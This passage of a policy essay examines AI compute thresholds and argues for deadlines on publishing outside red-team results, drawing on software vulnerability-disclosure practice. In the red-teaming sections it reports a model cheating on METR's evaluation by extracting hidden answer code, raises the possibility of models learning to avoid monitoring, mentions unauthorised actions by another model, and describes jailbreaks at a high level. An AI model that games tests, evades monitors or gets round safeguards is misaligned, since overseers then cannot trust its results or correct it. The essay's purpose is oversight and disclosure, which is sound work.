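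Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because of more careful selection of training data. A compute threshold that caught every worrying model in 2023 may therefore miss an equally capable model a few years later.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the companies with the most compute can use the better methods too, so the most capable models will still come from the largest runs. This is a good reply if the law is meant to warn of new dangers, which will probably appear at the frontier first, but it is weaker for dangers that are already well known. A model that can break into a hospital's network is still dangerous even if a larger model could do it a year earlier. The delay before other models catch up with the frontier may also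 be short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six or seven months earlier. Epoch gave no compute figure for GLM-5.3, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

A count of training compute leaves out the extra computing a model can do when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it examined counts only training and attaches no duty to this later computation. It gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the European and American thresholds.

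*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. With equal weights, using a hundred times less training compute and a hundred times more compute per answer would leave a model's score unchanged. The weights are hard to choose because they probably differ from task to task. The customer also decides how long the model runs, often months after the developer has filed its report. A regulator could address this by scoring each model at the longest run time its developer sells, but that would not work for models people run on their own machines.

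A more practical reply is that the leading reasoning models are large anyway. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1 and o3 were probably built on models above 10^25 FLOP. A small model that needs a hundred times more computation per answer also costs about a hundred times as much to use, which should deter casual criminals, though maybe not for long. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

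**Distilled models.** Twig, distilled from Larch and trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, might have learned many of Larch's dangerous skills while staying under the EU threshold. Counting Larch's compute as well would fix this, but it would also cover a tiny phone model that had learned from Larch how to tidy up emails. No rule for adding up FLOP can separate the two, because they differ in how much of Larch's ability they learned. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. However, officials would first have to find out that Twig existed and had these skills.

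Some specialised models could be dangerous with far less compute. Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none that anyone had made public, so a threshold at that level currently misses every specialised biology model. European law would exclude these models whatever their size, because its duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines exclude a model that can only predict the weather, and the same reasoning would exclude one that can only design viruses.

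President Biden's order set a much lower compute threshold for biological models. That was sensible, and legislators could revive it. But this approach only works for dangers that someone has anticipated, and each new category needs its own threshold. For some dangers, it may be easier to control the materials, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6 times a year. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about 18 months, which is enough to cover the gap between the European and American thresholds.

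By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were probably above 10^26. Grok-3 was the first in Epoch's data to reach that level, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. These projections are very uncertain, and the 2030 figure ranges from 61 in Epoch's more cautious scenario to 528 in its more aggressive one.

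The Commission must adjust the European threshold when technology requires it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing the number, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Companies also want to know which rules will apply to models they are already planning.

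Whether to raise or lower a stale threshold depends on what the law is for. If the law is meant to catch any model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year. If the law is meant to watch the frontier, the threshold has to rise, because the number of models is growing and officials cannot study hundreds of them closely. The FRONTIER Act allows its threshold only to rise.

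European law also defines the capabilities that create systemic risk as those matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard shifts as those models improve. A developer that argues its model is no longer near the frontier must supply the evidence, cannot cite its safeguards as the reason, and remains bound by the extra duties while it waits for a decision. This process is workable for a few models, but handling dozens of requests would take far more work than updating a single compute threshold.

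### Revenue, capability tests and regulating the company

The main alternatives to a compute threshold are a monetary threshold, tests of what a model can do, and duties that apply to a company whatever model it is working on.

A cost trigger has the advantage that companies already keep audited accounts. Casper and colleagues want one alongside the compute trigger because it is hard to evade both at once. A developer that buys training data written by human experts spends a great deal of money but uses no compute, while one that generates the data by machine uses a lot of compute and spends little. A developer that pays an outside company to run part of the work may not know how much compute that took, but it will have a record of what it paid.

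Spending thresholds become outdated just as quickly, though. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic now spends in about three months what a company must spend over three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Revenue is a worse test than spending because it measures what a company sells and is a poor guide to what it is building.

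Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about. A rule based on them could cover Twig and exempt a large but unimpressive model. But a test needs a finished or nearly finished model, and officials have to know the model exists before they can ask for one. Testing every model would also be expensive, and the results depend on how hard the testers try, so capability tests cannot easily replace compute as the first filter. Heim and Koessler use compute only to pick out models for closer examination, and that examination determines which safeguards the models need.

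Regulation could also apply to the company instead of the model. Casper and colleagues briefly mention this option for families of models that differ only by a little fine-tuning, where separate paperwork for each would be pointless. It would also help with several of the problems above. If Larch's developer had duties as a company, they would cover Larch during its months of internal use, Twig after it, and whatever the company's agents were doing throughout. Nobody would need to decide how much of Larch's compute to count toward Twig. A count of 235 models would also be less alarming if only one or two dozen companies were responsible for them.

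Placing duties on companies has its own problems. The law still has to choose which companies to cover, again by compute or money. A group could put its riskiest work in a separate firm, so the law would have to treat formal partners as one developer, as Casper and colleagues do. A new company that built something dangerous on top of a free open model might spend too little to be covered. A large company, meanwhile, might have to fill in forms about plainly harmless products.

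California and New York already take a mixed approach, in which building one very large model places duties on the whole company. This seems the right general design, because training compute is a good way to identify the few companies that can build the largest models but a much worse way to tell which of their models are dangerous. The more duties a law places on the company, the less it matters that Twig falls on the wrong side of the compute threshold.

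### What the published figure would add

Officials learn from a threshold only whether a model's training compute is above or below it. With the figure itself, they would also know that Larch used three times the American threshold and how much more compute it used than the developer's previous model. A tenfold increase in one generation is a good reason to test a model earlier and more thoroughly. At present only the EU's officials receive the figure.

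Few companies voluntarily publish their training compute. Of the 13 that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run, and both also gave the total including research and development. DeepSeek came third, meeting four of the nine indicators on compute, including its hardware and how long the run took. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine. In general, developers disclosed least about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute, so the existing disclosures are mostly about models that no threshold was designed to cover.

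Outsiders can try to estimate training compute, but both formulas need facts that the leading companies withhold. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. The hardware method often fails too. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that Epoch's database gives the training hardware for only 38 percent of notable closed models.

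Epoch grades its estimates by how much it trusts them. Of its 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, nine are "high-precision", 14 are "low-precision" and ten are "speculative". It gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. None of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is in the high-precision group. Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The American threshold of 10^26 lies inside that range, so somebody outside Anthropic could not tell from this estimate whether the threshold covered the model.

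This uncertainty might not matter much if the only purpose were to identify frontier developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are already well known to be among them. The estimates are good enough to show that a company operates on a very large scale, and newspaper readers have little need for more precise figures.

The stronger argument for publication is that it would show whether the thresholds still work. To measure how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute now is, researchers need both the training compute and the test scores for the same model. For many leading models they have only the scores and infer the compute from them. They can't use those estimates to test whether compute predicts scores, because the estimates already assume that it does. A few years of actual compute figures would let lawmakers see how fast the relationship was changing and base the next threshold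 on evidence rather than habit.

Real figures would also make a moving threshold possible. A law could cover, for example, any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. In Epoch's central projection, only about 11 notable new models would meet that threshold in 2030, a manageable number for a regulator. Applying such a rule requires knowing how large the largest run was. A government could collect the figures privately and announce only the resulting threshold, which would address much of the companies' concern about what rivals might learn from the figures.

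A total compute figure alone would not be enough, whoever receives it. One developer might include reinforcement learning, rejected synthetic data and a teacher model while another counted only pre-training, and readers could wrongly assume that the two totals were comparable. A useful disclosure would include a total calculated under a common rule, the method used to produce it, and separate figures for pre-training, later training, synthetic data and any teacher model. Developers already have to collect most of this information for their own budgets.

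## Publishing external red-team results by a deadline

Officials can tell from a compute figure how large a model is. To learn what the model will do when someone tries to make it misbehave, they need people to test it, preferably people who don't work for the developer. The developer usually chooses these outside testers and often influences what they publish. A publication deadline would end that influence after a fixed time, even if the findings were awkward, but no current law sets one for red-teaming.

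### One engagement from contract to publication

METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 under an agreement with OpenAI, which controlled access to the model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models. METR therefore wouldn't lose a fee by publishing unfavorable results, but a company could still decide not to invite it to test the next model.

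OpenAI gave the testers both the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company also answered a questionnaire and shared internal incidents (METR, 2026). Many testers get much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement "black-box" access, in which testers send prompts and read the output. With "white-box" access, they could also examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it.

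Testers are often short of time too. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, by contrast, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and in October 2026 it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

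For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. Both sides informally understood that the approval was only meant to catch confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The informal understanding held, but the report was fairly reassuring, and the understanding would be much harder to maintain for a report that might stop a launch.

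METR's summary came out on 26 June, the same day as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It was important that METR could write its own summary, because a developer summarising the results in one line could have chosen whichever figure it liked.

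SecureBio, which works on biological risks, published its own findings on the same model. After the limited release, it tested how well the model distinguished dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent.

Government institutes sometimes get deeper access than private testers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. AISI can also publish quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the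 model.

### Late, missing and selective results

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model".

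In both cases the company used its own classification of the product as an excuse. A legal deadline therefore has to define "release" and "covered model" in terms the developer can't choose. California's compute threshold does this for covered models, but it might have missed both of these models. Epoch AI thought two models were probably above the threshold by mid-2025, and neither of these was among them.

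The gaps are much larger in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. Companies may have tested more models privately, and many of the 857 were probably too weak to need much testing.

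A company can also publish a great deal and still leave out what it promised. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to comply with California's SB 53, commits it to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and pointed to results it had published under an older framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that made the complaint, says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

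The Midas Project was able to find this gap by comparing public documents, a method that would not have worked for an outside tester's report that OpenAI had kept private. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that, because SB 53 provides no independent verification, enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general.

Outside reviewers can also catch errors in what a company does publish. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey about how people used the model. METR reviewed that section in May. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and thought the survey was too small and crude to show much. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had come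 out since. It published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, so readers could see what had changed. This is a good practice that a publication rule could require.

Government testers can also stop publishing their results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026 it announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web reported that the Commerce Department later removed the announcement without explanation. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked for CAISI to resume publishing its evaluations. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the administration to explain press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing its assessments. CAISI has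 still published some work, including an assessment on NIST's site of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that June. A deadline that applied only to companies would not have required CAISI to publish its evaluations of American models.

### What starts the clock

Release is the obvious point to start counting toward the deadline, because anyone can see when it happens and customers need the information then. But developers increasingly release models in stages, so the rule would have to say which stage counts. GPT-5.6, for example, went to a small group of trusted partners in June and to everyone else in July. The sensible choice is the date when anyone outside the company first gets the model for ordinary use.

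Releases can also be delayed or cancelled. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as prepared to wait longer if progress is poor. Delaying may well be responsible, but it would also postpone any report due at release. OpenAI cancelled a model over safety concerns, according to the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). If outsiders had tested that model, a deadline based on release would never have arrived, even though their findings might be among the most worrying of the year.

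If the publication deadline is counted from the end of testing, delaying or cancelling the model's release doesn't postpone it. The developer could still try to prolong testing indefinitely by sending a slightly newer version every few weeks and calling the work unfinished. The contract should therefore set the last day of access in advance, and testing of later versions should have its own deadline.

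The publication deadline could also be counted from the day staff first use a model for real work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Developers can identify this date. OpenAI, for example, describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models that can block internal use, so it should know when it cleared each model. But often no outsider has tested the model by then, so there are no external results to publish. First internal use works better as the deadline for starting outside testing.

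### How long it runs and what may stay secret

Some existing reviews give an idea of how much time outsiders need.

| What outsiders examined | Delay between the developer's release or report and their findings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by METR | None |
| Mythos, by AISI | 6 days |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks, by AISI | About 3 weeks |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report of February 2026, by METR | 29 days |
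| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, by METR | At least 7 weeks |
| Section on automated research in the same report, by METR | At least 9 weeks |

Testers who mostly had to describe what a model did produced results fastest. UK AISI took longer over GPT-6 Astra, and the longest reviews examined a company's whole argument about risk. During the sabotage review, METR also received a revised version of Anthropic's report on 3 March. A single 30-day deadline would suit tests of a model but would be too short for reviews of a company's whole risk argument.

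The right deadline also depends on what the testers found. If a model can plan a cyberattack, the developer can't remove that ability in a month, and there is little reason to withhold the finding once customers have the model. If testers found a way past a safeguard, publishing it before the fix would help attackers. Software companies commonly get about 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, which seems a reasonable maximum here too. So a rule could require findings about abilities to be published by the model's release and allow up to 90 days for the details of a broken safeguard.

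A public red-team report can be useful without details that should stay secret, such as the exact prompts and any dangerous output they produced. It does need to say which version the testers had, how long they had it, what kind of access they got, what went wrong, how serious it was, and whether the developer has fixed it. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would let developers redact trade secrets, confidential business information and dangerous details as long as they briefly identified and justified each redaction. That is a good minimum, but "confidential business information" could cover almost anything an outside tester learns.

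A government institute would be a better judge of extension requests than the developer, which has an interest in delay, or the tester, which may find it hard to refuse if it hopes for more work. However, the trouble at CAISI shows that politicians can silence such an institute. Allowing only one 30-day extension, with a public notice giving the reason, would limit the damage from a bad decision.

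The simplest rule is that the tester may publish after the deadline, regardless of any contract. OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions would then end at the deadline. The rule would work even if no official ever reviewed the case. Fines would still be necessary when the tester prefers not to publish.

Grace periods need care because they can excuse late publication. Anthropic's framework includes a "right to cure", which gives developers 30 days to correct a violation before they face a penalty. Under such a rule, Google could have published the Gemini card three weeks late without penalty. Anthropic has since proposed a stricter law. According to Quartz, the June 2026 proposal would require at least one qualified independent evaluator to review a developer's results and would tie penalties to global revenue. But the developer would still publish the summaries.

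### One finding under two rules

Suppose Larch's outside testers finish on 19 June, having found a way past its safeguards that gets it to help break into computer networks. Larch goes on sale on 15 July.

If the law requires publication at release, the developer has 26 days to fix the problem, delay the launch, or decide to launch anyway and disclose the weakness. The public learns of the weakness on the first day that outsiders can exploit it. But if the developer postpones Larch until October, the finding stays private until then, even though its engineers have been running the model since April. If it abandons Larch, nobody outside the company ever learns of a weakness that its next model may share.

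Under a rule of 90 days after testing, the finding comes out by 17 September whatever happens to the launch. This gives the developer time for a careful repair, but by then Larch has been on sale for 64 days. A criminal who discovers the same weakness in early September can break into the hospital's records before anyone there can read about it.

The better rule would combine the two. On 15 July the developer would publish a short notice saying that testers had got past Larch's safeguards against network attacks and whether the method still worked. The full report would follow by 17 September, even if the launch never happened. The firm that handles the hospital's security would probably read the notice, though the hospital's staff might not.

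### Objections to a deadline

Deadlines can make testing worse. A company that must publish at launch may give outsiders four days instead of four weeks, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that longer tests let evaluators design new methods and fix their own mistakes. Hurried testers can miss a dangerous ability or wrongly report one. Counting the main deadline from the end of testing removes part of this pressure, because longer testing then doesn't reduce the time for writing. A minimum testing period would remove more, and the twenty business days recommended by the European Code would be a sensible starting point. It would also help if testers could publish an inconclusive result, as METR did with its three time horizons, without being treated as having missed the deadline.

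Developers might also invite fewer outsiders to test their models, an objection with some recent support. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, weeks after AISI had described unauthorised actions by the previous version. The timing doesn't prove that AISI's findings led to its exclusion. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, which could also explain the decision, though a similar restriction on Mythos 5 had not excluded AISI.

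As with other disclosure duties, the law would have to require the testing as well as the report. Otherwise, a strict publication rule could easily leave the public with less information than it has now. Testing in Britain is still voluntary, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has not ruled out legislation.

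Testers can reveal a serious weakness without teaching attackers how to exploit it, as SecureBio did by reporting a refusal rate. Even a vague notice does real harm by showing criminals where to look, but they are already looking, and users can't protect themselves against a weakness they don't know about. Testers' access may be more dangerous than their reports, since testers hold secrets that thieves want. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in 2026, though it believes they got no sensitive information. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, worked with specialists to match each kind of access to its risks and ways of reducing them.

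The hardest objection to a deadline is that a model's flaws are often harder to fix than software bugs. A developer that blocks one way past a safeguard may find that a slightly different one works the next day, and it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Google argues that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, saying that some defences can block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Neither view is a good argument for withholding results permanently. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, 90 days is often enough. If Google is right, the developer will often have no complete fix by day 90, and waiting longer would only keep the public ignorant of a lasting weakness.

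### Reporting on a calendar

METR would prefer to move away from reports tied to each release. It argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use can cause harm and that thieves can steal an unreleased model, so a test just before launch comes too late for some risks. METR (2025) announced in its progress report that November that it would work with companies on regular assessments of each company as a whole. Arnold and Llerena add that periodic reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch.

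The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation helps explain the preference for calendar deadlines. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, because that suggested it would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't distinguish the two, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems. Such access is easier to arrange a few times a year than before every launch. Fixed dates also prevent arguments over whether a release is "experimental" or a model is "frontier", since the report is due either way.

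But reports on a fixed schedule can miss a period of internal use or come long after a model's launch. With a report every thirteen weeks, a six-week period of internal use like that of Mythos Preview would include a reporting date slightly less than half the time. A model launched the day after a report would be on sale for three months before the next one. If the outside review then took nine weeks (METR's review of Anthropic's August report took at least that long), readers would wait about five months after launch for an independent opinion.

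METR still tests individual models and published a summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so reports on each model and periodic reports on the company can coexist. The best arrangement is probably a short outside report on each new model and a longer periodic one on the company, including what its staff do with unreleased models. If lawmakers could choose only one, the choice would depend on whether they worried more about customers harming people, which release reports do more to address, or about what happens inside the company, which periodic reports do more to reveal.

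### Researchers nobody invited

People who have no contract with an AI company find many weaknesses in its models. A researcher using an ordinary account may find a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to find jailbreaks, even by someone who only wants to report the result.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2024) asks developers for two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. A researcher who loses access halfway through a study can't finish it. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair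 appeal after a suspension.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and co-authors, dealt with what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, reporting programmes at every major developer with legal protection for those who use them, and a central body to pass reports on to other developers. The central body is necessary because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

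Progress by August 2026 was modest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be accepted into a programme and sign an NDA with no end date. Anthropic forbids participants in its programme from discussing flaws without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their security programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence of a jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

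Companies may stay silent for legal reasons. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the company knew about the danger, and a victim's lawyer could later use that record to show negligence. A safe harbour for researchers does not remove this risk. If the publication deadline were counted from the report's arrival, whether or not the company replied, companies would have much less reason to stay silent.

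Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is a better precedent. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and can tell other affected companies about it. However, the programme pays nothing, and participants must agree the timing with Anthropic before they publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe the company opened it because of government pressure, after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to the model.

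They want developers to publish their standards for grading the severity of jailbreaks, and to let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn all affected companies and governments at once, and set a limited embargo. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has a stake in how companies treat testers. But the proposal would also open the field to FAR.AI's competitors, and Gleave's experience is useful evidence. Even with good contacts, FAR.AI finds that companies dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

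A clearinghouse would have to decide whom to trust with dangerous material, and strict identity checks could drive away the anonymous hobbyists who find many jailbreaks. It could build on FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026. FLARE-AI sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988, but developers can ignore the reports the center sends them.

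## Cybersecurity: deadlines for disclosing flaws and duties to report attacks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) usually publishes a software flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the software company has ignored it. Software security has used deadlines like this since at least 2000, so it is the best place to look for evidence on whether they work. It also has separate rules for attacks. Someone who finds a flaw that could be exploited normally reports it to the company that can repair it, while a growing number of laws require the victim of an attack to report it to the government.

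### How a flaw becomes public

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first and the public later. Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious web page can take over a browser. The researcher sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the problem. The vendor confirms the flaw, decides how urgent it is, then writes, tests and releases a fix. The researcher then publishes the technical details, which help other companies check their own products.

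If the vendor does not reply, or the flaw affects many products, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, so the vendor cannot delay publication by not replying. The center tries to warn companies that build on the vendor's software, sends the vendor a reminder, and then publishes.

Hernan (2000) announced the 45-day rule in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The rule applied whether or not a patch existed. According to Government Technology, the center would withhold exploits, the working code that turns a flaw into an attack. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the same deadline and nearly the same wording. The center may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

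Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, has changed its rules more often. Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Project Zero (2019) says that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline, and from February 2015 it allowed 14 more days if the vendor had a fix due in that time.

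In 2020 the team tried publishing every flaw on day 90, even if the vendor had fixed it on day 20. It hoped vendors would hurry, because an early fix would give users longer to install it before the details came out. Willis (2021) saw no significant change in how fast vendors patched, and vendors complained that the details were appearing before most users had updated. The team switched to a "90+30" rule, under which details came out 30 days after a timely fix. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47 and details published on day 77. Willis expected to tighten the terms to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they stayed at 90 and 30 until November 2026.

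Willis (2025) announced that the team would also publicly name the vendor and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but give no technical details. This was meant to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, because a fix often takes months to reach those products.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of them before the team published. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the team introduced a 14-day grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298, or four-fifths, during the grace period. Monthly release schedules probably explain some of these late fixes, since they can delay a finished fix until a few days after day 90. But with so many fixes arriving just before the final cut-off, vendors appear to be scheduling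 their work around the deadline.

Vendors might have fixed most of these flaws within three months even without a deadline. Project Zero says one vendor's response became 40 percent faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Neither comparison has a control group, and the whole industry was getting better at updates during those years.

The yearly averages are hard to interpret. Schoen (2022) found that the average time to fix a Project Zero report fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, but warned that the samples were small and that the team's choice of targets could affect the results. The figures cover Apple, Microsoft, Google, Linux and a group of about forty other vendors. If each had kept its 2019 share of the reports, the average would still have fallen to about 53 days. But most of that fall comes from the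 group of other vendors, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29 while the mix of companies in it probably changed. If that group's average had stayed at 63, the overall average would have been about 62 days. The large vendors therefore improved only modestly. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so it can't by itself explain a change from one year to the next.

Vendors may also give these reports priority over others. Schoen points out that a well-known team with a publication date gets unusually quick attention, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have handled its reports at the expense of others. If so, part of the measured gain came from making other researchers' reports wait longer.

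The best independent evidence comes from an older study by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and co-authors, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). It combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched public flaws and secret ones. At any given moment, publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch. If the vendor would otherwise have taken another 50 days on average, that would cut the wait to about 20. Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish early, so differences between the flaws may account for some of this effect. The study also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication.

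In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found that flaws with a published patch drew more attacks on average than either secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. Attacks spiked when a patch was released for a previously secret flaw, presumably because attackers could study the patch and target people who had not installed it. A deadline that only speeds up the writing of patches therefore does not protect people who are slow to install them.

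### What a longer deadline costs

Let p be the chance that attackers find a secret flaw for themselves in any one week. If that chance stays the same, the probability that they have found it after t weeks is

1 − (1 − p)^t

With p at 2 percent, an illustrative figure, the risk is about 12 percent over 45 days and 23 percent over 13 weeks.

A deadline is only worth having if the threat of publication makes vendors fix flaws sooner in general, so the preceding point does not by itself justify the shortest possible one. If day 90 arrives without a fix and the finder stays silent for another week, only attackers who already have the flaw can use it, and there is a 77 percent chance that there are none. If the finder publishes, every attacker can try. Publication therefore makes that week more dangerous, unless users can protect themselves in some other way, such as by switching off the faulty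 feature.

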